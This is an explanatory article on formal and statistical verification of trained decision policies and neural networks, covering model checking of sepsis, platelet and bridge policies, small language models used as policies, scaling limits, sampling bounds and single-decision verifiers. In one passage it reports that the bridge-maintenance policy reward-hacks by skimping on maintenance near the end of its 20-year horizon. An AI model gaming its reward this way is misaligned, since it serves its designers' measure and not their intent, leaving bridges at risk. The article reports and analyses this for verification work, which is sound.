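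The full MDP was by far the fastest to check because it requires no network queries, but its values don't describe the trained policy. The most-probable-action version takes much less computation than the weighted one, and it is exact for a policy that always takes its most probable action. Developers who can choose should therefore consider making the policy deterministic after training and verifying that version.

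### What three studies from 2026 found

The 2026 studies of sepsis treatment, platelet orders and bridge maintenance compare each trained policy with the best value any policy can achieve in the same MDP.

| Event | Trained policy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patient survives | 0.8751 | 0.8751 |
| Platelet stock empty within 200 steps | 0.029 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Platelet stock full within 200 steps | 0.0105 | 0 |
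| Any bridge fails within 20 years | 0.0355 | 0 |
| Maintenance budget reaches zero | 0.0000012 | 0 |

The best values come from separate calculations, so a single policy need not achieve both platelet values at once.

All three studies also try to explain the policy's behaviour. Several of their methods do this by changing the network, its observations or its actions, then rebuilding the chain and measuring how much the property value changes.

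In the full MDP from *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, the probability of survival is 0.633 under the worst possible policy, so a policy that scored 0.65 would be nearly as bad as the model allows. No policy can bring the probability of entering a state labelled with severe organ failure below 0.4428. The trained policy reaches the optimum, but the network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a filter replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found this policy unaided.

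The policy reaches all 717 states of the MDP but only 35,045 of its 112,821 transitions. It gives no treatment in 32.4% of the states, and about 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving treatment. 54.1% of patients receive the maximum fluid dose without blood-pressure drugs at some point.

Gross disconnected one input at a time and recomputed the probability of survival to find out which measurements the policy relies on. Survival fell the most without the input for fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross also shuffled the values of each input between states and counted how often the chosen action changed. By that measure, the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose without responding to the patient's condition, and that this could fail with patients unlike those in the data.

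The evidence only justifies suspecting this. The network only had to tell 716 clusters apart, and the previous dose may be a convenient way to do so. Disconnecting an input also produces observations that never appeared in training. The study also reports that a patient will, with probability 1, reach a state where the previous dose ranks first, but this adds little because the previous dose ranks first in 93.4% of states.

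The platelet policy reaches only 5,209 of the MDP's 1.68 million states. Gross used the "until" operator to separate sudden stockouts from gradual ones. With probability 0.015, the stock stays at five units or more until it becomes empty, so about half of the 0.029 stockout probability comes from stockouts without a low-stock warning. A blood bank that relied on staff to step in at low stock would miss those cases.

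Disconnecting the input for the freshest platelets raised the probability of an empty stock by 1,048%, from 0.029 to about 0.33. Disconnecting the next-freshest raised it by 883%. Disconnecting the pending order made no difference, which Gross attributes to the policy inferring what it needs from the stock. A simpler explanation is that, in the model, yesterday's order has already joined the fresh stock by the time the policy places a new one.

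Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy places the larger order in 11.8% of its reachable states, yet the probability of an empty stock fell only from 0.029 to 0.0287. Gross infers that the policy places these orders when it has plenty of stock. But the policy may instead spend much less than 11.8% of its time in those states. Computing how often it visits them would distinguish the two explanations.

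Another query computed the average number of steps before the policy first places an order of each size. Six or seven of the 31 sizes never occur (the study gives both figures), and the first order of 19 units takes about 400 million steps on average. A one-sided solver can stop too early on an event this slow, so the 400 million figure is worth recomputing with a two-sided solver.

**Bridges.** Gross finds that the policy is most sensitive to the condition of bridge 1, as measured by the gradient, which is how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in an input. When bridge 2 is in the worst condition, the output still reacts more to the condition of bridge 1 than to that of bridge 2. When bridge 3 is the worst, its condition ranks sixth of the seven inputs.

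Another experiment in the same study limits what one can conclude from this. Gross reduced the observed condition of bridge 1 from ten levels to three, and the probability of failure changed only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. The network's output is highly sensitive to this input, but the input's exact value hardly affects safety. The two measures can differ because a gradient describes the network's output at one moment, while the recomputed probability includes everything that follows.

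Gross interprets the near-zero probability of exhausting the budget as conservative spending, but the budget counts as exhausted only when exactly nothing is left. The policy's most common choice is minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third, which costs 4 units. Two such years reduce a full budget of 10 units to 2, which doesn't count as exhausted but is too little to pay for that choice again. A property such as "the policy selects an action that costs more than the remaining budget" would test the spending more directly.

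Earlier, a false observation of the year doubled the failure probability. Gross calls the underlying behaviour reward hacking, meaning that a policy earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Cheaper maintenance earns more reward, and what happens after year 20 doesn't affect the reward, so the policy saves money near the end of the 20 years.

### Language models as policies

COOL-MC only needs an action for each state, so the policy doesn't have to come from reinforcement learning. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the same construction to five small open-source language models. For each state, the program writes a prompt that describes the task and the current situation and asks for the name of one action. A parser extracts the action from the reply, and the program can use a default action if the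 reply contains no valid one. The verified policy is therefore the combination of prompt, model and parser, and changing any of them requires a new check.

The models had to keep a taxi from running out of fuel, cross the frozen lake, and trade in a simplified stock market without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure in each task, with policies from reinforcement learning for comparison.

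| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen lake: in the water | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

An agent that picks directions at random on the frozen lake falls in with probability 0.986, so four of the five models did hardly better than chance. Mistral's policy falls in with probability 0, the lowest in the table, but it also never reaches the frisbee. Its chain has only four states, and even the shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven cells. Four states and ten transitions are exactly what results if the model always answers "up" and the agent slides along the top row forever. An "until" property that required the agent to reach the frisbee would have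 given Mistral the worst score.

The zero probabilities for the taxi have a similar weakness. The prompt mentioned only the taxi's position, its fuel and the petrol station, so the models couldn't plan for passengers. DeepSeek's chain has six states, and two of its replies contained no valid action. The taxi policy from reinforcement learning reaches 252 states because it also carries passengers.

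These models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and Gross and colleagues didn't try to optimize the prompts. The results are evidence that the method works, but they don't indicate how larger or newer models would perform. Speed is also a practical obstacle, because DeepSeek writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its frozen-lake chain of 17 states took more than four hours to build, while the reinforcement learning policy's chain took less than a second.

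The method also assumes that the language model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Language models normally draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so the study fixed the random seed at 42 for every query. The property value holds only for that seed, and another seed could produce a different policy with a different failure probability. Treating the language model as a stochastic policy would cover all seeds, but this requires the probability of every action, and Ollama, the program that ran the models, didn't provide word probabilities at the time. Even with a fixed seed, a reply may change if the language model is updated or runs on different hardware. A developer could avoid this by storing each reply during the construction and deploying the resulting table of states and actions. The table would cover every state the policy can reach in the formal model,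 but not situations the formal model leaves out.

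## What to do when the model is too large to check exactly

An exact check has to store every state and transition that the policy can reach, so it stops when the computer runs out of memory or the analyst runs out of time. This happens on a small grid in the collision-avoidance benchmark that Gross and three co-authors used in 2022, where an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on n × n cells. The agent and obstacles have two coordinates each, so there are n⁶ combinations of positions, or a million on a 10 × 10 grid.

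### Where the exact computation stops

| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Transitions in the full MDP | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 118,595,768 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 211,956,692 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 359,797,152 | 6,619 s | failed |

These times come from a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid was already too large for Storm. With the trained policy fixed, Storm could check the two smaller grids, and it computed that the agent survives for an average of 471 steps on the first and 546 on the second. COOL-MC built the chain for the 12 × 12 grid in almost two hours, but Storm failed to check it.

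The likely cause is a lack of memory. If each transition takes 16 bytes, eight for the number of the next state and eight for the probability, one copy of the 12 × 12 chain takes roughly 1.4 GB. The solver also needs working space, and the operating system and the neural network share the same 8 GB.

Twice the memory holds about twice as many states, but the number of states grows with the sixth power of n, so the side of the grid grows by only 12%. A laptop with 16 GB would go from 11 × 11 to about 12 × 12. A third obstacle would multiply the number of states by another n², or 100 on the smallest of these grids. The requirement can also add states. Marzari and colleagues point out that the product of a model with the automaton for an LTL formula can be exponentially larger than the model alone.

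On the two grids that Storm could check, building the chain took two to three milliseconds per state, more than twelve times as long as checking it. Passing many states to the network at once would probably shorten the build, but it wouldn't reduce the memory that the finished chain needs.

Later studies with Storm ran into limits of a similar size. On a machine with 16 GB of memory, Storm checked the full bridge MDP, which has 50.9 million transitions. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025), it ran out of memory on a machine of the same size while checking a game with 31.5 million states and 516.5 million transitions. An ordinary computer can therefore handle about 50 million transitions but fails somewhere beyond that. Checking all attacks within a bound reaches the limit sooner, because each state then allows several actions.

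### How much fixing the policy saves

The induced chain can be a tiny part of the MDP or nearly all of it. The table gives the share that remains in seven of the models described so far.

| Model | States kept | Transitions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Platelet inventory | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Taxi | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Three bridges | 18% | 0.4% |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 93% | 25% |
| James Bond | 93% | 35% |
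| Sepsis treatment | 100% | 31% |
| Avoidance, stochastic policy | 100% | 58% |

Fixing the policy shrinks the model a lot when the agent's choices determine most of the features. A platelet policy that orders sensibly keeps the stock within a narrow range, so most combinations of stock and age never occur. In the collision benchmark, the obstacles can reach any combination of positions whatever the agent does, so fixing the policy removes transitions but no states. The number of transitions falls about fourfold, as expected if the agent chooses one of four moves in each state. The bridge chain loses far more transitions than states because the policy discards up to 62 of the 63 affordable maintenance combinations in each state.

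In an extreme case, Gross had 100 agents take turns in a simple gambling game. Even if each agent could only be in or out of the game, the features would allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but the trained agents reached only 100 states. The size of the full MDP is therefore a poor guide to whether a check is feasible. A better guide is the number of distinct states the policy visits in simulation. If that number levels off as the simulation runs, the chain is probably small enough to build, but if almost every step still leads to a new state after a million steps, it probably isn't.

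### Asking a smaller question

When the whole task is too large to check, an exact answer about part of it may still be useful. The same 2025 study modelled a battle between two trained agents in the game Pokémon. For a complete battle, in which each side starts with 100 hit points, building the full MDP used up the memory, and building the induced chain hadn't finished after 24 hours. Gross then checked only the endgame. With 5 hit points on each side and no healing items, the chain has 213 states, and the first agent wins with probability 0.34. With 20 hit points and one healing item, the chain has 6,720 states and took 401 seconds. At that speed, 24 hours would allow about 1.4 million states.

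Each of these probabilities holds only for battles that have reached that endgame. The probability of winning a complete battle is the sum of the win probabilities for all the endgames, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. If the weights come from sampling, the total is an estimate even though every endgame result is exact.

Shortening the time limit also narrows what the check covers. In the platelet study, Gross computed the probability of an empty stock for limits between 150 and 400 steps. The probability rose by about 11% on average with every 25 steps added and nearly tripled over the whole range, so a result for 150 steps is a poor guide to the risk over a year of operation.

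A result for a small version of the task may not hold for the large one. For example, the two taxi policies failed at a third job.

### Merging values and merging states

Feature abstraction groups several values of a feature together, as with the taxi's imprecise fuel gauge. Gross and the co-authors write a state as a pair (q, i), where i is the feature to be coarsened and q is everything else. The permissive policy is then:

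τ(q, i) = { π(q, k) : k is in the same group as i }

The trained policy's property value lies between Pmin and Pmax, and smaller groups bring these bounds closer together. In the taxi example, merging only fuel levels 8 to 10 left a smaller gap than merging more levels did.

The abstraction coarsens what the policy observes, but the true fuel level stays in the model. Since the trained policy's action is always among the allowed actions, the abstracted model contains every state of the original chain and may contain more. This form of feature abstraction is useful for imprecise sensors, but it doesn't reduce the number of states.

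Reducing that number requires merging the true states as well. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) divides the state space into cells and uses a neural network verifier to find every action the network could choose in each cell. The analysis then assumes that any point in the cell could produce any of those actions, which over-approximates the policy and widens the bounds. The merged states may also lead to different next states, which widens the bounds further.

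Merging states can produce bounds that rule out no probability at all, as the example of the robot and the pit shows. The robot starts in cell 2, the pit is in cell 0 and the dock is in cell 3. If an analyst merges cells 1 and 2, the robot may behave in the merged cell as it does in cell 1, where it can fall into the pit but can't dock, or as it does in cell 2, where it can dock but can't fall. In the worst case it behaves as in cell 1 at every step and eventually falls in with probability 1. In the best case it always behaves as in cell 2, and the probability is 0. The true probability is 1/91.

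Merging states keeps the result exact when the merged states behave alike. If the two obstacles in the collision benchmark follow the same movement rule, swapping their positions does not change the risk of collision, and treating swapped positions as one state would reduce the 10 × 10 grid from 1,000,000 states to 505,000. This is valid only if the policy also chooses the same action after a swap, which a neural network seldom guarantees. A small program that sorts the obstacles' positions before passing them to the network would guarantee this, as long as the deployed system includes that program.

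Splitting a cell tightens the bounds but adds states. Predicate abstraction instead merges states that satisfy the same conditions. Other schemes replace the network with a decision tree whose regions are easier to analyse.

### Remapping what the policy observes

The sorting program is an example of feature remapping, which changes the observation by a fixed rule μ before the policy receives it:

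τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i))

For example, the taxi might treat every fuel level from 6 to 10 as 6. The remapped policy still picks one action per state, so the model checker returns a single probability instead of two bounds. That probability applies to the deployed system only if the system uses the same remapping.

Remapping doesn't by itself make the check faster. When Gross made the bridge policy observe the same year of the budget cycle at every step, the chains had 18,218 to 27,210 states, compared with 27,033 for the unmodified policy. But the computations took 1,788 to 2,540 seconds, compared with less than a minute for the unmodified policy.

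A remapping reduces the number of states only if it makes a feature irrelevant. The modeller can delete a feature if the policy always observes the same value for it and neither the property nor the other features depend on its true value. The year of the budget cycle has to stay in the model because it determines when new money arrives.

### Exploring only the likely part

Partial exploration stops building the chain before it is complete and computes the probability of failure twice. Treating every unexplored state as safe gives a lower bound, and treating every unexplored state as a failure gives an upper bound. If the limit in the requirement lies outside the two bounds, the bounds settle whether the policy meets the requirement. Otherwise the construction continues, preferably with the states that runs reach most often. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes Using Learning Algorithms*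 (Brázdil et al., 2014) uses simulated runs to find those states.

Suppose the pit is a million cells to the left of the robot's start and the dock is still one cell to the right. An analyst explores only the dock, the start and the five cells to the left of it, and treats the sixth cell to the left as the pit. The robot gets that far only if its moves fail much more often than they succeed, so the upper bound on its chance of reaching the pit is 0.0000017. The unexplored cells can't raise this bound, however many there are, so exploring seven states is enough to prove a limit of one in 100,000.

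The method works well when a few states account for most of the probability. It is poorly suited to the collision benchmark because the agent survives for hundreds of steps, which gives the obstacles time to spread over the grid. With a limit of a few steps, there would be far fewer states to explore.

Partial exploration suits stochastic policies, which can reach nearly every state. Suppose the analyst leaves out actions whose combined probability is at most one in a million in any state. Over 100 steps, the probability that a run takes an omitted action is at most 0.0001, so the two bounds differ by no more than that. This reasoning fails without a step limit, as the collisions in Crazy Climber showed.

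### Sampling runs

Statistical model checking simulates runs of the policy, tests the property on each and reports the share that satisfy it. The simulator only has to store the current state, so memory is no longer a problem. The result is an estimate, which becomes more precise with more runs.

If p is the true probability and p̂ is the share observed in n independent runs, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of an error of t or more:

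Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2 · n · t²)

To keep this chance below δ, one needs n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²) runs.

| Largest error | Confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra runs, but ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so estimating the probability of a collision within 100 steps to within 0.01 takes at most about 1.8 million queries to the network on a grid of any size. Sampling therefore remains possible on a 20 × 20 grid, where building the exact chain would take up to 64 million queries, but it saves no queries on the 10 × 10 grid, where the exact chain takes one million.

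The main weakness of testing with sampled runs is that it can miss rare failures. The robot reaches the pit with probability 1/91, so the chance of never seeing this in 100 runs is (90/91)¹⁰⁰, or about one in three. After 100 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below 0.03. Lowering that bound to 0.01 takes 299 runs without a failure. The bridge policy exhausts its budget with probability 0.0000012, so a tester would need about 2.6 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

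The choice of formula matters for small probabilities. After 100 runs without a failure, the textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width, as if failure were impossible. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution. It can also need far fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality, which has to allow for probabilities near one half. To show that the robot's 1/91 exceeds a limit of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.9 million runs and the Clopper–Pearson interval roughly 40,000. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) covers methods whose error rate stays within the stated bound, for expected values as well as probabilities. Expected values are harder because a quantity such as the time until a collision has no upper limit, and Hoeffding's inequality requires one.

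If testers compute a 95% interval after every batch of runs and stop as soon as it supports their claim, the chance of a wrong conclusion exceeds 5%, even if the formula for the interval is valid. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) avoids this by using a sequence of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value, so testers can stop at any time.

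Properties without a step limit cause a different problem, because every simulation has to stop at some point. A run that hasn't failed after 1,000 steps may fail later, and counting it as safe biases the estimated failure probability downward. The tester should either put the step limit into the property or show separately that later failures are unlikely.

Plain sampling also needs a rule for every choice, which a permissive policy doesn't provide, so its simulated runs can't give Pmax or Pmin. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) belongs to a line of work that draws many complete policies at random, estimates the value of each and keeps the best. A high value found this way is evidence that the true maximum is at least about as high, but the true maximum could be much higher.

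### Deep statistical model checking and its successors

Gros and colleagues introduced deep statistical model checking in 2020. The simulator runs an MDP and uses the trained network to choose an action whenever the MDP requires one. As in COOL-MC, the method does not use the network's internal structure. According to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), the test case was a driving task in which a car has to reach its goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall.

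*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method still requires an executable formal model written in the JANI language. It also reports that researchers later used the results to improve policies during reinforcement learning and built the method into MoGym, a toolbox that combines training and verification.

*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives a good reason to sample whole runs instead of scoring individual decisions. On the frozen lake, a learned policy that agrees with an expert in every state but one, where it steps toward a hole, would have almost perfect accuracy but could still do much worse in play. However, the paper's own estimates for the frozen lake use between 1 and 100 runs. For a reward between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error after 100 runs at about 0.14 with 95% confidence, which is enough to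 expose a disastrous policy but not a slightly unsafe one.

Sampling also works for policies with memory, which COOL-MC can't check unless the state includes the history. A recurrent network summarises past observations in a list of numbers called its hidden state, and an exact check would have to determine which hidden states can occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as computationally prohibitive. Its method, RNN-ProVe, learns to approximate the hidden states that the policy's own runs can produce, then samples from them to estimate how often the policy misbehaves. The estimate's accuracy depends on both the approximation and the number of samples.

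### Choosing a method

No method suits every model and property, as Gross and colleagues observe. The table is for an ordinary computer with 8 to 16 GB of memory.

| Size and kind of model | Method | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Induced chain of up to about 50 million transitions, even if the full MDP is much larger | Build the chain and solve it | One probability, with only a small numerical error |
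| Whole task too large, but a part of it is small enough | Exact check from chosen starting states or with a shorter time limit | Exact for that part only |
| Chain too large, but runs stay mostly in a few states | Partial exploration | A guaranteed lower and upper bound |
| Chain too large, but many states behave alike | Merge states into cells | A guaranteed lower and upper bound, possibly far apart |
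| Small enough model, coarse sensor readings, known rounding rule | Feature remapping | One probability, for the remapped policy |
| Small enough model, coarse sensor readings, unknown rounding | Feature abstraction | Pmin and Pmax |
| Chain too large and probability widely spread, or a policy with memory | Sampling with a step limit | An estimate with a stated error and confidence |
| Chain too large, probability widely spread, failure very rare | Sampling | An upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence after n runs without a failure |

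## How to check the network's single decisions over a range of inputs

Unlike every method so far, a single-decision check needs neither a model nor a simulator of the environment. It takes a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs and determines whether the network maps any input in X to an output in Y. The result covers infinitely many inputs at once, but only one decision per input.

### The input set and the forbidden outputs

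The survey by Marzari and colleagues uses the example of a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The policy network scores three actions, forward (y₀), left (y₁) and right (y₂), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must never choose forward, even if the sensor is slightly wrong. X therefore contains the usual readings for this situation and every reading within ε of them. Y contains all outputs with y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂), so a tie counts as a violation.

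It is easy to specify the safe outputs as Y by mistake. The survey defines Y as the unsafe set, but its example gives the safe condition, max(y₁, y₂) > y₀. A solver given this condition as Y would report correct turns as violations. Most solvers return "sat" if they find an input that leads to Y and "unsat" if they prove that none exists, so "unsat" is the desired result.

For a stochastic policy, this Y covers only the most probable action. The robot could still occasionally sample "forward", so Y should instead contain all outputs that give "forward" more than some small probability.

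The network below is small enough to check by hand. The robot has two lidar beams pointing ahead, with readings a and b in metres, and chooses between going forward and turning.

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 2)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

forward = h₁ + h₂

turn = 1.6

The function max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block in networks of this kind. It is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. The obstacle is 1 m away and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, so a and b lie between 0.5 and 1.5. With accurate readings, both hidden units are 0 and the robot turns. The check must determine whether the robot also turns for all other readings in this range.

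### Exact search

Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can find its largest value. Two units give four cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | Forward score | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2a − 2 | 1 |
| on | off | a + b − 2 | 1 |
| off | on | a − b | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The forward score never exceeds 1, so the robot turns for every reading in X. If the score for turning were 0.9, the search would return a counterexample such as a = b = 1.5.

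A mixed-integer solver handles the cases by adding a variable d₁ that must be 0 or 1. Write z₁ for a + b − 2, which lies between −1 and 1. The solver replaces the first unit with four linear constraints:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≤ d₁, h₁ ≤ z₁ + 1 − d₁

Setting d₁ = 1 forces h₁ = z₁, and setting d₁ = 0 forces h₁ = 0. The solver can then rule out many combinations of 0s and 1s without trying each one.

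Satisfiability solvers postpone the case split. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced such a solver and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. The solver first looks for values that satisfy only the linear constraints, and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent. In the robot example, it might start with a = b = 1 and h₁ = 1.6, although h₁ should then be 0. It tries to repair such mismatches one by one and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if necessary.

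Postponing splits matters because each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. ReLUs that stay on or stay off for every input in X need no split, so a small X is usually much easier to check than a large one.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids the cases by computing an over-approximation of the outputs. In its simplest form, interval propagation, it calculates a lowest and a highest value for each unit, one layer at a time. For the robot:

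1. a + b − 2 lies between 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1 and 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. a − b lies between 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The forward score lies between 0 and 2.

The score for turning is 1.6, so these bounds can't rule out going forward. The upper bound is twice the true maximum because the two hidden units can't both reach 1 at the same time. The first reaches 1 only when b = 1.5 and the second only when b = 0.5, but the intervals don't reflect that both units depend on the same b.

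Linear bounds keep this information. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes CROWN, a method that bounds each output above and below by a linear formula in the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. This gives:

h₁ ≤ (a + b − 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (a − b + 1)/2

forward ≤ a ≤ 1.5

The b cancels, and 1.5 is less than 1.6, so a single pass proves that the robot always turns. Linear bounds take more computation than intervals and are still not exact, since the true maximum is 1. They also become looser as X grows, because a straight line fits the bend in a ReLU less closely over a wider range.

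### Three outcomes, and what to do with the third

If the computed outputs don't overlap Y, the network is safe for every input in X. If they all lie inside Y, every input in X causes a violation. For example, if both readings are between 1.9 and 2, then h₁ is at least 1.8 and the robot always goes forward. If the outputs overlap Y only partly, the check is inconclusive. Under the survey's formal definition, there is a violation only when all the computed outputs lie inside Y, so "no violation" under this definition doesn't prove safety.

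The remedy for an undecided check is to split X and repeat the calculation on the parts, a procedure known as branch and bound:

```
check(X, Y):
    waiting = [X]
    while waiting is not empty:
        B = take a box out of waiting
        R = bounds on the network's outputs over B
        if R and Y do not overlap: continue
        x = any input in B
        if network(x) is in Y: return x as a counterexample
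        split B in two and put both halves in waiting
    return "no input in X leads to Y"
```

If we check the robot with intervals alone, splitting at b = 1 lowers the upper bound on the forward score to 1.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. Splitting at a = 1 completes the proof only for the half with the smaller readings, where the bound is 1. The bound is still 2 in the other half, which needs another split. Verifiers therefore put much effort into choosing where to split. For images with thousands of inputs, it is more practical to split a ReLU into its on and off cases than to divide the inputs.

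In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially. Dividing each input into 16 intervals gives about a million boxes for five inputs and about a trillion for ten. Splitting ReLUs can double the work with each additional unit. Better bounds often avoid most of these splits, but probably no method avoids them in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. A ReLU network can encode a logical formula, with inputs that stand for true or false and an output that lands in Y only if the formula is true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any given formula can be made true, which no known method can do.

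### Which tools to use

The best evidence on current tools comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a high rank is some evidence that a tool is reliable, though it doesn't prove that the tool is sound.

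SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, came ninth out of thirteen. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if both fail. This order is sensible for anyone starting out, because finding a counterexample makes the proof attempt unnecessary.

In the survey's own comparison, many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On policies trained by reinforcement learning, bound propagation outpaced exact solvers as the number of properties grew. The comparison used only fully connected ReLU networks, so the ranking may not apply to other designs.

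An "unsat" answer isn't always a proof. SobolBox, another entry in the competition, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimization, and its developer describes its "unsat" results as high-confidence but unsound. Because rounding can cause errors in sound methods too, the organizers in 2026 reran every counterexample on the original network. If a violation appeared only when they allowed an error of up to 0.0001 in the output constraints, the tool that reported it still received its points, but the result didn't count against tools that had answered "unsat". An analyst can similarly rerun each counterexample on the deployed network and require the safe action to score higher than the others by a small margin.

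These checks can find faults that ordinary testing misses. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies to steer an agent around obstacles and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. Such inputs might never occur in practice, but the same five policies did collide in a separate measurement without any safety mechanism, at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%.

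### Where the policy fails, and how often

One counterexample doesn't show whether a policy fails at a single point or across a large region, so a yes-or-no check can't rank policies that all violate the same property. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires that the network never give "clear of conflict" the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 34 of the 45 networks violate it.

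Enumeration computes the whole set of inputs in X that lead to Y. The violation rate is the size of this set divided by the size of X. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that computes this rate exactly. It calls a verifier twice on each box of inputs, once to look for a violation and once to look for a safe input. If only one kind exists, the box is finished. If both exist, the algorithm halves the box and checks each half the same way.

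This took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, and with five inputs it didn't finish in 24 hours. The paper's approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the input set so that about half of the sampled violations fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It then counts the violations exactly in the small part that remains and scales the result up. In four hours, it established with 99% confidence that one of the ACAS Xu networks violates the property above for between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs.

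Counting the violating inputs exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. This is because the translation from formulas to networks gives each solution exactly one violating input, so the two counts are equal. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a solution exists if and only if the count is above zero.

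Approximate methods usually return a set of boxes or other simple shapes, whose quality is described by two numbers. Coverage is the share of the true region that the returned set contains. Error is the share of the returned set that lies outside the true region. Suppose the robot's readings can be wrong by 1 m instead of 0.5 m, so that a and b range from 0 to 2. The robot then wrongly goes forward for 11% of pairs of readings. Most of these pairs form the strip where a is at least 1.8, and the rest form two small triangles beside it. Returning only the strip gives 90.9% coverage with no error. Widening the strip to start at a = 1.7 raises coverage to 97.7%, but it also raises error to 28% because it includes readings for which the robot correctly turns.

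The July 2026 survey reports the following figures for VCAS, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and Dubin's rejoin, a task in which an aircraft has to rejoin a formation:

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
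| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The figures come from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RF-ProVe, so the method's developers ran the comparison themselves. They set a coverage target of 90% for both tasks and estimated the coverage of the approximate methods from 10,000 random inputs. On VCAS, all three approximate methods stopped soon after reaching the target, so the small differences in their coverage mean little. On Dubin's rejoin, PREMAP took about ten times as long as RF-ProVe and still missed the target.

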